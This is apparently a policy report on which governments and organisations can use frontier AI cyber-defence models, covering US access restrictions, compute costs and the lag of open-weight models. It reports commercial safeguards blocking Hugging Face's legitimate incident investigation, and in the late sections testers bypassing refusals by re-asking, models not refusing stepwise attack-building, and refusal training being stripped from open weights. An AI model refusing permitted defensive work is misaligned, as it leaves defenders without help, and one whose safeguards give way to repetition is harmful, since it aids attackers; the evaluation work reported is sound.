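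In early August, the administration reportedly finalized the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for, but CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, and some of its warnings are hypothetical, such as that the administration could give one political party early access and deny it to the other. But the pressure on developers is plausible even if the administration has no hidden motive, because they now know how quickly an export order can follow if they refuse a request.

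Secrecy also leaves foreign governments unable to tell which models the framework covers, how long US testing lasts, or whether a developer may share a covered model with them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed foreign access among the unknowns on October 13. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms.

### AISI loses access and gets it back

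AISI was better placed to get access than almost any other foreign body. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, AISI did not get it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had been clear that no organization outside the United States had the model.

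Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint, relaying the report, quotes a senior official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to judge from AISI's record, because AISI could have tested Fable 5 and Astra before their public release even if US testers always went first. The change in September may have been in how long AISI had to wait, rather than in who tested first.

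The accounts also differ on who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British. ITPro writes that Anthropic declined to submit it. Mint says Anthropic was apparently following a White House request, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls it an order. British officials quoted in the *Financial Times* suspected a wider protectionist turn among US technology companies. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with its government may withhold a model without being ordered to, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is following a request or being cautious on its own.

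According to Butcher, *The Telegraph* reported on October 11 that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. It is unclear from the report whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1. If the reversal holds, the UK has roughly the same access it had in the summer. But it regained that access through a minister's lobbying, and a country without close ties to Washington or a respected testing institute of its own would have less to bargain with.

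The loss mattered even though AISI mostly tests models rather than using them to defend networks. A government that cannot examine a new model must rely on the developer or the US government to find out what attackers may soon be able to do. It might learn only after release that the model can break into the software its hospitals use.

In September, US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. On December 3, administration officials and the signatories met and set dates for hiring outside auditors, introducing internal controls and having board committees review compliance. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern foreign access.

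### Which foreign bodies did get access?

Some allies still had access despite the restrictions. In November, OpenAI listed foreign organizations that use its cyber models or Daybreak tools. They include NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, ENISA (the European Union's cyber agency), and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

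OpenAI puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, input and output combined, which is well beyond a trial. If NATO used them all for reading, the models could read ten million tokens of code 30,000 times. ENISA and Poland's response team have used the models to find flaws and got them fixed, so at least some of these grants have led to useful work. The access is still conditional, because OpenAI is an American company and the US government could try to use the same export rules against it that it used against Anthropic.

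All the bodies on OpenAI's list are in Europe or belong to NATO. The list includes no government in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. But it comes from a page about helping NATO and its allies, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the world, and governments in those regions may have unannounced access. Glasswing's international membership doesn't show whether they do, because a power company in Brazil or India could be a partner without its government having any access.

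For most of the world's governments, public evidence does not show whether they have direct access to a restricted American model. Those without it can still use ordinary public models when these are available, but they cannot use the strongest tools to search software that only they run.

### How good is the case for putting US systems first?

US officials have a serious reason for their order of priority. Stanciuc reports that in a government test, an Anthropic Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. Anyone else with that model might find similar flaws before the Americans repaired them. Each new user also gives spies another target. And the US government answers to American voters, who would not easily forgive it for giving foreign agencies the model while American power stations were still exposed.

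This reason supports a head start, but it should end when the urgent repairs are done. The June order is a rough guide to a reasonable length, since it allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. US organizations had Mythos 5.1 from September 1, and the first report that AISI's access was restored came 40 days later. The government's testing presumably began before September, so the full gap between American and British access was probably longer.

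Allies also lose less when US systems are put first if US testers report the flaws they find in widely used software, because the fixes then reach allies too. But a spy agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret if it can exploit it. Stanciuc reports that US agencies including the NSA were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defense. An ally told to wait until US systems are secure therefore cannot be sure that US testers will report every flaw they find in software the ally uses.

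That reason is an even weaker argument against letting AISI test a model. AISI's work on Fable 5 was part of the effort to find weaknesses in the model's safeguards before attackers did, which also protects Americans. Letting a foreign government run a model against any network it likes is riskier than letting a trusted institute test the model under agreed limits, and the US government could treat the two differently.

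Critics also see the policy as inconsistent. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, objected in June that officials who wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China were barring Britain from the best US models (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A defender of the directive could answer that a model with a known bypass is a more immediate danger than a chip. But that would justify a short emergency ban on everyone without a vetted need, and it would not explain why citizenship should be the test.

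Foreign governments most need predictability. If the UK knew that it would get each new model 30 days after US testers, it could plan for the delay by hiring staff, booking computing capacity and asking developers for interim protection. It can do little about a rule it has not seen or a shutdown with 90 minutes' notice. Washington could make access dependable and still let its own testers see each model first. It could publish how long it will hold a model, which allied bodies are eligible afterwards, and what would justify suspending their access.

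A president who made such a promise could still break it. Middle powers, countries with significant resources but no frontier developers to match the American and Chinese ones, are therefore also looking for ways to depend less on US goodwill.

### What can middle powers do together?

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. The paper, which predates the events of the summer, holds that a middle power cannot become fully independent. It describes four strategies that a country could combine. The examples and assessments in the table are illustrations.

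| Strategy | Example | What it offers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize in part of the AI supply chain | A country makes equipment that every advanced chip factory needs | Something to trade for access | Other countries learn to make the equipment |
| Align with one superpower | An ally signs an agreement for early access to American models | The strongest models, as long as relations are good | The superpower's priorities change |
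| Pool resources with peers | Six countries pay for a shared model and computing center | A service that no foreign developer can switch off | The model is weaker, or the members cannot agree on who uses it |
| Hedge among suppliers | A ministry keeps a second model ready to take over | Continuity when one supplier withdraws | The substitute cannot do the most demanding work |

Most of the foreign agencies with known access to American models have in effect chosen alignment with the United States. A Chatham House paper warns that this strategy relies on one superpower staying willing and able to provide access. A country may also have to accept that superpower's standards and lose access to the rival bloc's technology. The paper recommends "informed dependence", in which a government formalizes the terms, knows what it is giving in return, monitors the risks and keeps other options open.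 For AISI, the terms might include a maximum wait for each new model and advance notice of any suspension.

Pooling could make these terms easier to get. A small country that asks for guaranteed access on its own can offer little more than a modest contract. Twenty countries negotiating together would be a large customer, and they might include suppliers of equipment that US developers need. They could also share one vetted testing team, so a country with three AI specialists would benefit from a staff of a hundred. But they would still depend on an American model, and a directive like the one in June would cut off all twenty at once.

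Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, wants middle powers to build their own frontier models together. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he argues that countries without such models will bear the risks of AI while getting few of its benefits, and will have little economic leverage if the dominant power wants something from them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also warns against dependence, but argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole AI industry and should not try to become self-sufficient. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls total self-reliance an illusion.

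These positions are closer than they appear, because a joint model would be useful even if it never matched the best. If the strongest American model found 90 serious flaws in a government's software and a jointly owned one found 60, most defenders would prefer the American model. But if Washington suspended access to it, the joint model would still find those 60, while a country with no substitute would find none with AI. Whether a joint model is worth its cost depends on how often suspensions happen and how quickly the model would fall behind. The participants would also have to run it on hardware they control, since they would gain little by replacing dependence on American models with dependence on American data centers.

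Leicht's more ambitious goal, economic leverage, would require a model much closer to the frontier, which would take years and a great deal of money to build. Governments that want protection against the next suspension need something sooner, and hedging is the quickest of the four strategies to start.

### Are Chinese models a dependable alternative?

Hedging often means keeping a Chinese model in reserve. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign ministry can run one without permission from either superpower. According to ORF Middle East, these models are now good enough for most business work and cost a fraction of what American developers charge. It advises middle powers to plan from the start for leaving any supplier, by making sure their systems can switch between models. RANE warns that US restrictions could help Chinese developers win customers abroad.

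The restricted American models are valuable to defenders because they can find flaws that human experts have missed, which is a higher standard than being good enough for most business work. Chatham House also cautions that a country that relies on open models such as DeepSeek's may still be dependent. It can keep the version it has but has no right to the next one.

The Chinese government's position is less clear. A company's decision to publish weights does not bind the government, which might see a Chinese model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5 much as the US government saw Mythos 5. The openness of Chinese developers so far is good evidence that foreign governments can get capable Chinese models today, but much weaker evidence that China would share a model whose abilities it considered vital to national security.

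## Who has the money, computing power and skills to use AI help?

A government with permission to use a strong model still has to pay for it, find the computing capacity to run it, and employ people who know how to use it. These requirements mostly favor rich countries, including some that have no frontier developer.

### Use by country

Microsoft provides the broadest comparison, with estimates of how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code). The table draws on Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Its second-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

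| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. But use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the South fell only slightly further behind in relative terms.

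AI use is highest outside the developers' home states. It is above 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, while the United States ranks 21st at 33.0%. Microsoft put China at 16.4% in the first quarter, but official Chinese statistics give a much higher figure, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. The same article notes that Microsoft counts the Emirates and Singapore as part of the North, which makes the label misleading.

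Microsoft estimates AI use from usage records of its own products, then adjusts for how many people have computers and how much they use phones instead (*AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). The records come mainly from Windows computers, Bing and Copilot. They capture only part of the use on Apple devices, and Microsoft lacks consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Anyone who visits one of 19 AI tools once in the period counts as a user, so the estimates don't distinguish occasional use from heavy use.

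Anthropic's figures are more informative about how heavily people use AI, though they cover only its own model, Claude. The usage index in Anthropic's *Economic Research* divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. In 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, a 23-fold difference per person. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per capita tended to have 0.7% higher use per person. If that held across the whole range, a country with ten times the GDP per capita would use Claude about five times as much per person (10 to the power of 0.7). Among middle-income countries alone, the relationship largely disappears. People who route their connections through another country also distort some scores, which probably explains why Seychelles scored very high.

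In January 2026, Anthropic reported that income still explained much of the difference in AI use between countries. Within the United States, use per person was evening out, and the states would reach the same level in two to five years if the trend continued. But American states share a currency, a main language and fairly good internet coverage, so their convergence is weak evidence that countries will converge too.

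### Where the chips are, and who owns them

Running a large AI model takes specialized chips, and most of them are in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there. About 10% has gone to China, including chips China makes itself, and about 18% to all other countries combined. Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's total.

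Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure is close to the American share of locations only by coincidence, because a company based in one country can put its chips in another. Epoch adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100 equivalents based on peak speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a given job.

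These totals do not show what is available in any particular small country. In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three things a government might want: AI chips on its territory, data centers owned by domestic companies, and chips supplied by domestic companies. They checked what nine cloud providers, with about 70% of the world market, offer in each location. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 "cloud regions", or clusters of data centers, had AI chips, and these were spread across 33 countries. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

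OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that this method detects whether a location has AI chips but not how many. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions (20%) but 72% of capacity in Epoch's estimate, so American sites are probably much larger than average. The count also leaves out private clusters, public supercomputers and small local providers, so a country missing from the list may still have some AI chips, though they would be harder for a ministry there to find.

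A country may not fully control the data centers on its soil. American law can reach American companies abroad, so the US government could in principle restrict what customers do in a data center in Warsaw or Jakarta if an American company runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those made up 48% of the total investment, and 56% of the investment in projects reported to involve AI. Companies from the host country operated 11% of the total by value, though that share could be higher because the study found no named operator for another 36%. The data end in 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

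### Why AI help is scarcer than software

AI help is more like hired labor than ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy once it is written. Each task occupies chips that nobody else can use at that moment, and harder tasks occupy them for longer.

Two organizations with the same model and the same permission to use it could get quite different protection from it, depending on how many searches they can afford. Suppose each search of a program has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular serious flaw. A hundred searches would have about a 63% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and three hundred would have about a 95% chance. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, a search that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs $375, so a hundred searches would cost $37,500 and three hundred would cost $112,500.

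AI developers also compete with other buyers for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 capacity for research and training, and the rest to serve about a billion users. It has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's capacity quadrupled, so one of the largest buyers increased its share. The chip supply chain is "increasingly strained", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

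When computing capacity runs short, a provider can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or serve its biggest customers first, all of which are hard on small buyers. The Decoder reports that the startups Qhala and Amini in Kenya lack local capacity and work at night, when they can rent it more cheaply abroad. That wouldn't work for an emergency response team, which may need capacity at any hour.

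Patches for widely used software still spread at almost no cost. Scarce AI help therefore matters most for work that only one user needs, such as searching a national tax portal's code for flaws or preparing a foreign ministry for a negotiation.

### What would NATO's use cost?

NATO is one of the few foreign public bodies publicly known to use a frontier developer's models heavily. OpenAI puts its use at up to 300 billion tokens a month but gives no price. Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview ($25 per million tokens read, $125 per million written) gives a rough sense of scale, though it is a competitor's price for a particularly expensive model. At that price, the monthly bill for 300 billion tokens would depend on the mix of tokens read and written as follows.

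| Share of tokens read | Cost of reading | Cost of writing | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 × $25 = $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million |
| 90% | 270,000 × $25 = $6.75 million | 30,000 × $125 = $3.75 million | $10.5 million |
| 50% | 150,000 × $25 = $3.75 million | 150,000 × $125 = $18.75 million | $22.5 million |

NATO's real bill is unknown and could be much smaller. OpenAI counts "raw" tokens, which presumably include text that users send repeatedly. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed and stored (cached). If NATO got a 90% discount on four fifths of the text it sends, the middle row would fall from $10.5 million to about $5.6 million. A large customer may also negotiate a lower rate or use cheaper models for easy work.

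Consider a hypothetical small country whose cyber agency has $10 million a year to cover all its expenses. At the list price and the middle mix, one month of NATO's peak use would cost more than that. If the agency spent 5% of its budget, or $500,000, on the model, it could run 1,333 of the $375 searches. They would use about 15 billion tokens, which NATO would use in a day and a half at its peak rate.

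Those searches would still let the agency examine the tax portal, the land registry, the voter roll and the customs system 300 times each. It would then have none left for the hospitals, or for checking the same four systems again after their next major update. A larger agency with the same model could do all of these checks.

### Skills, data, language and procurement

The European agencies that use these models needed skilled staff to get results. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. According to OpenAI, researchers directed the work, tested each finding on real systems and coordinated disclosure with the manufacturer. MikroTik then released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. In a separate review of 27 software projects by two European Union cyber bodies, maintainers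 confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. That rate excludes reports they did not assess, and experts may have discarded many false alarms beforehand.

The quality of an organization's records also affects how much AI can help it. A model can help a customs office spot suspicious shipments, for example, only if the office has reliable digital records of past ones. If half of those records are on paper and the rest use three different codes for the same product, the office has to fix them first, which takes clerks and money rather than a better model.

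Language is a separate obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for training models, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Better models can lower this barrier. Microsoft gives improved performance in Asian languages as one reason for faster growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. In Thailand, the share of people using AI rose from 12.4% to 13.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news service. Microsoft's report also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection.

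These figures cover whole populations, and a government can lag far behind its citizens. A Thai civil servant might use a chatbot at home but be forbidden to paste official documents into it at work. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* links high national use to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government adoption, citing the Emirates as an example. That is plausible, but the Emirates are also rich, so their success does not show that the same policies would work as well in Malawi.

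Procurement rules can stop a ministry from using AI even when it has the money and staff. A tender that takes 18 months may specify a model that is obsolete by the time officials sign the contract. Ministries also usually set their budgets a year ahead, while the cost of AI depends on how much work it does. Companies struggle with this too. ITPro reports that 89% of enterprises have scaled back AI projects because of token costs, which were volatile in 2026. But a company can ask its board for more money mid-year, while a ministry may have to wait for parliament to approve it.

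Rules about where data may go are another obstacle. If the law requires a ministry to process citizens' records within the country, and the big cloud providers have no AI chips there, the ministry cannot lawfully use their services for those records. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products meant to give governments more control over their data and computing. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, finds that these products increase domestic control but often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. For example, a government might gain control of where its records are stored but still rely on an American company for every model update.

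Small firms face similar problems to small states, because much of the cost of using AI safely does not depend on size. Suppose a firm needs two engineers, at $100,000 a year each, to check the model's work and protect the firm's data. They would cost $40 per employee a year in a firm of 5,000 people and $4,000 in a firm of 50. The small firm will probably buy a ready-made product instead. That may be adequate for routine work, but the firm then gets only the AI help that a vendor has found worth packaging for customers of its size.

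### Will falling prices close the gap?

Optimists expect inequality in AI use to shrink by itself, much as it did with mobile phones. Considerable evidence supports this view. AI usage rates rose in nearly every economy in the second quarter of 2026, and anyone with a phone and a connection can use a capable public model. Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while its electricity use only about tripled, so computing capacity per watt rose by roughly a third each year. Better chips and better-designed models should both make a given task cheaper over time.

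Even when prices fall quickly, buyers with less money get access to each new level of capability later. Suppose that a leading government pays $10 million for a year of work with the newest model, a small government can afford $1 million, and the price of the same work falls by two thirds each year. The work will cost about $3.3 million after one year and $1.1 million after two, so the small government can afford it after about 2.1 years. By then, the leader has a newer model. If the leader can spend *k* times as much, and the price of a given amount of work falls to 1/*f* of its level each year, the smaller buyer waits log *k* ÷ log *f* years.

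The small government would wait only one year if prices fell by 90% a year instead of two thirds. It would wait longer if the leader's spending rose. OpenAI's spending on computing, for example, is due to triple in 2026. If the leader's budget tripled every year while the small government's stayed level and prices fell by two thirds a year, the small government would keep getting better AI, but its wait would grow by a year each year.

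The formula assumes that money is the only barrier. Poor records, missing staff and slow procurement would lengthen the wait, while subsidies would shorten it. A small agency would also wait less if it got more from each search than a large one does. The formula also assumes that small buyers want what leaders have, which is often untrue. Last year's model may be good enough for translating tax forms or summarizing public comments, and for such work falling prices will probably close most of the gap that matters.

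Waiting for a newer model matters much more when an opponent can already use it. A tax office defending its portal with last year's bug finder may miss flaws that criminals can find with this year's. A negotiator using an older model could likewise miss a loophole that the other side's AI adviser finds. A consumer subscription would help neither of them much, because the strongest cyber models are not on public sale and a serious search needs far more computing power than a subscription provides. Downloadable models could shorten the wait for users who can get the chips to run them.

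## Do open-weight models narrow the gap?

Open-weight models narrow the gap for organizations with enough computing capacity and technical staff to run them. In 2026, researchers estimated that the best of them trailed the strongest closed models by roughly three to eight months, measured by public release date. But attackers can download them on the same day as defenders, and the best ones increasingly come from China.

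### What a download provides

A ministry with its own copy of a model does not need permission to use it or risk having it shut off remotely. It can also keep confidential records in the building and train the model further, for example on old incident reports in the national language. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges most of these benefits, although AISI's main concern is misuse.

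The hardware needed to run a large open-weight model is harder to get than the weights. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone require six chips. Smaller models are easier to run but further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

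Someone also has to install an open-weight model, connect it to the organization's systems and fix it when it stops working. The developer of a hosted model does much of this for its customers, but Z.ai has no obligation to do it for a health ministry that downloaded GLM-5.2 for free.

An organization without chips can pay someone else to run the model. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM-5.2. A search that reads ten million tokens and writes one million therefore costs $18.40, compared with $375 for Mythos Preview. For $37,500, a defender could run 100 searches with Mythos Preview or about 2,000 with GLM-5.2. If each Mythos search had a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw and each GLM search had a 0.1% chance, the GLM searches would have an 87% chance of finding it, compared with 63% for the Mythos searches. But if the flaw is beyond GLM-5.2's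 ability, more searches won't help. Using Z.ai's own service also means giving up two advantages of downloading the model, which are privacy and protection against losing access.

### How far behind are they?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the model, the test and the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months.

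AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and with attacks on simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the highest of these estimates, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Hong, a reporter for Digital Today. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with earlier American models. At the low end, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the general index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

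The table orders the estimates by length of lag. CAISI named the models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the lags in those two rows are calculated from the release dates.

| Source | Open model | Test | What it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best model on each day | General index | Frontier at the time | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
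| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | Frontier at the time | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All benchmarks | Frontier at the time | About 8 |

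DeepSeek V4 Pro is five months behind in one row and eight in another, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. It also depends on the rule for catching up. Epoch's rule is generous because it can count an open model as level with a closed one that scores slightly higher. If the open model had to score strictly higher, Epoch's estimate of four months would rise to six.

Public tests may also overstate the ability of open models. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. CAISI's results are consistent with this. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. The gap is wider on the private test partly because the science questions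 are now too easy to separate strong models. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whereas its developer, Z.ai, claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. It narrowed on AISI's tests, which put it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 in May 2026. Its October 2026 estimate for hacking was 6 to 7 months. For cyber defense, the lag seems to be about half a year.

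A six-month lag can mean a large difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, asked Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to build attacks using 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved the most serious result, running whatever code the attacker wants. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

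Much smaller models can do some of what Mythos Preview does. R Street Institute cites a test in which Aisle, a security company, showed eight cheap open models the code containing one of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found, and all eight detected it. But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of finding a flaw in millions of lines. Aisle also has a commercial interest in showing that the restricted models are not special.

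These estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test, so they all understate how far a laggard relying on open weights is behind the developers of the closed models.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a slightly older AI model was more useful to Hugging Face's security team than newer ones, because the newer ones refused to help investigate an intrusion. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the team needed to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

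Hugging Face's team first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems during the analysis.

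Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese model also detected the attack, but Hugging Face describes using it only for the analysis afterwards. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face had already started containing and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact.

This case shows that a defender can have paid access to a frontier model and still be unable to use it in an emergency, and that a model some months behind the frontier can be good enough for serious defensive work. It is weak evidence of how a typical victim would fare, because Hugging Face hosts AI models and so had the chips and the engineers. A regional hospital with the same logs might not have managed to start the model that weekend. Hugging Face's business also benefits when people trust open models, and its disclosure gives no error rate for GLM-5.2's analysis.

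Better access to closed models might also have solved the problem. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, proposes giving verified American defenders full-strength tools, logging every action, and admitting new defenders quickly during a major incident. He concedes that an intruder could steal this access. He also discloses that his employer, Onebrief, which makes military planning software, has a commercial interest. ORF Middle East points out that nobody can know in advance who will be attacked, which is a problem for any scheme based on approved lists. Emergency approval would help, though perhaps not quickly enough for a foreign ministry that needs a US official's consent at a weekend.

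Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model installed and checked before an incident. It does not present its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Attackers download the same files

The most serious objection to relying on open models is that attackers get them at the same time and on the same terms. A closed model's developer can watch for abuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

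Attackers may not even need to do that. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network. The simulation is easier to attack than a real network because nobody is defending it and setting off alarms has no penalty.

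Equal access can also bring very unequal benefits. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. An attacker can find the flaw by reading the fix, and every user is exposed until the new version arrives. A town council gains no protection from this by having its own copy of GLM-5.3. It needs Firefox's developers to ship the update sooner and its own staff to install it.

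AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who already have the best closed models. A defender without that access can use the time to install patches and improve its basic security, but it cannot practice with the new capability. When the open version appears, the defender's staff and criminals start learning to use it at the same time. The defender is still better off than if only criminals had such a model.

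In June 2026, the Five Eyes signals intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly urged political and business leaders to act at once. They expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, which relays a Guardian report. The quoted passages concern frontier AI in general, not open weights in particular.

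Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the agencies as accepting that nobody can keep these capabilities away from malicious users. The title was an overstatement in June, when the best open model was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, but the agencies' estimate of "months" looks about right. If the lag stays between four and eight months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was introduced in April, should appear between August and December. GLM-5.3, announced in August, probably wasn't that equivalent. If Epoch counted back from the announcement, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of January or February.

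### Can users trust a model they did not train?

Downloading an open-weight model does not establish that it is aligned in the strong sense. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that most open-weight models are not strictly open-source, because their developers withhold the training data or methods. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data or methods for GLM-5.2. A user can inspect all 753 billion of its weights but cannot tell from them how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

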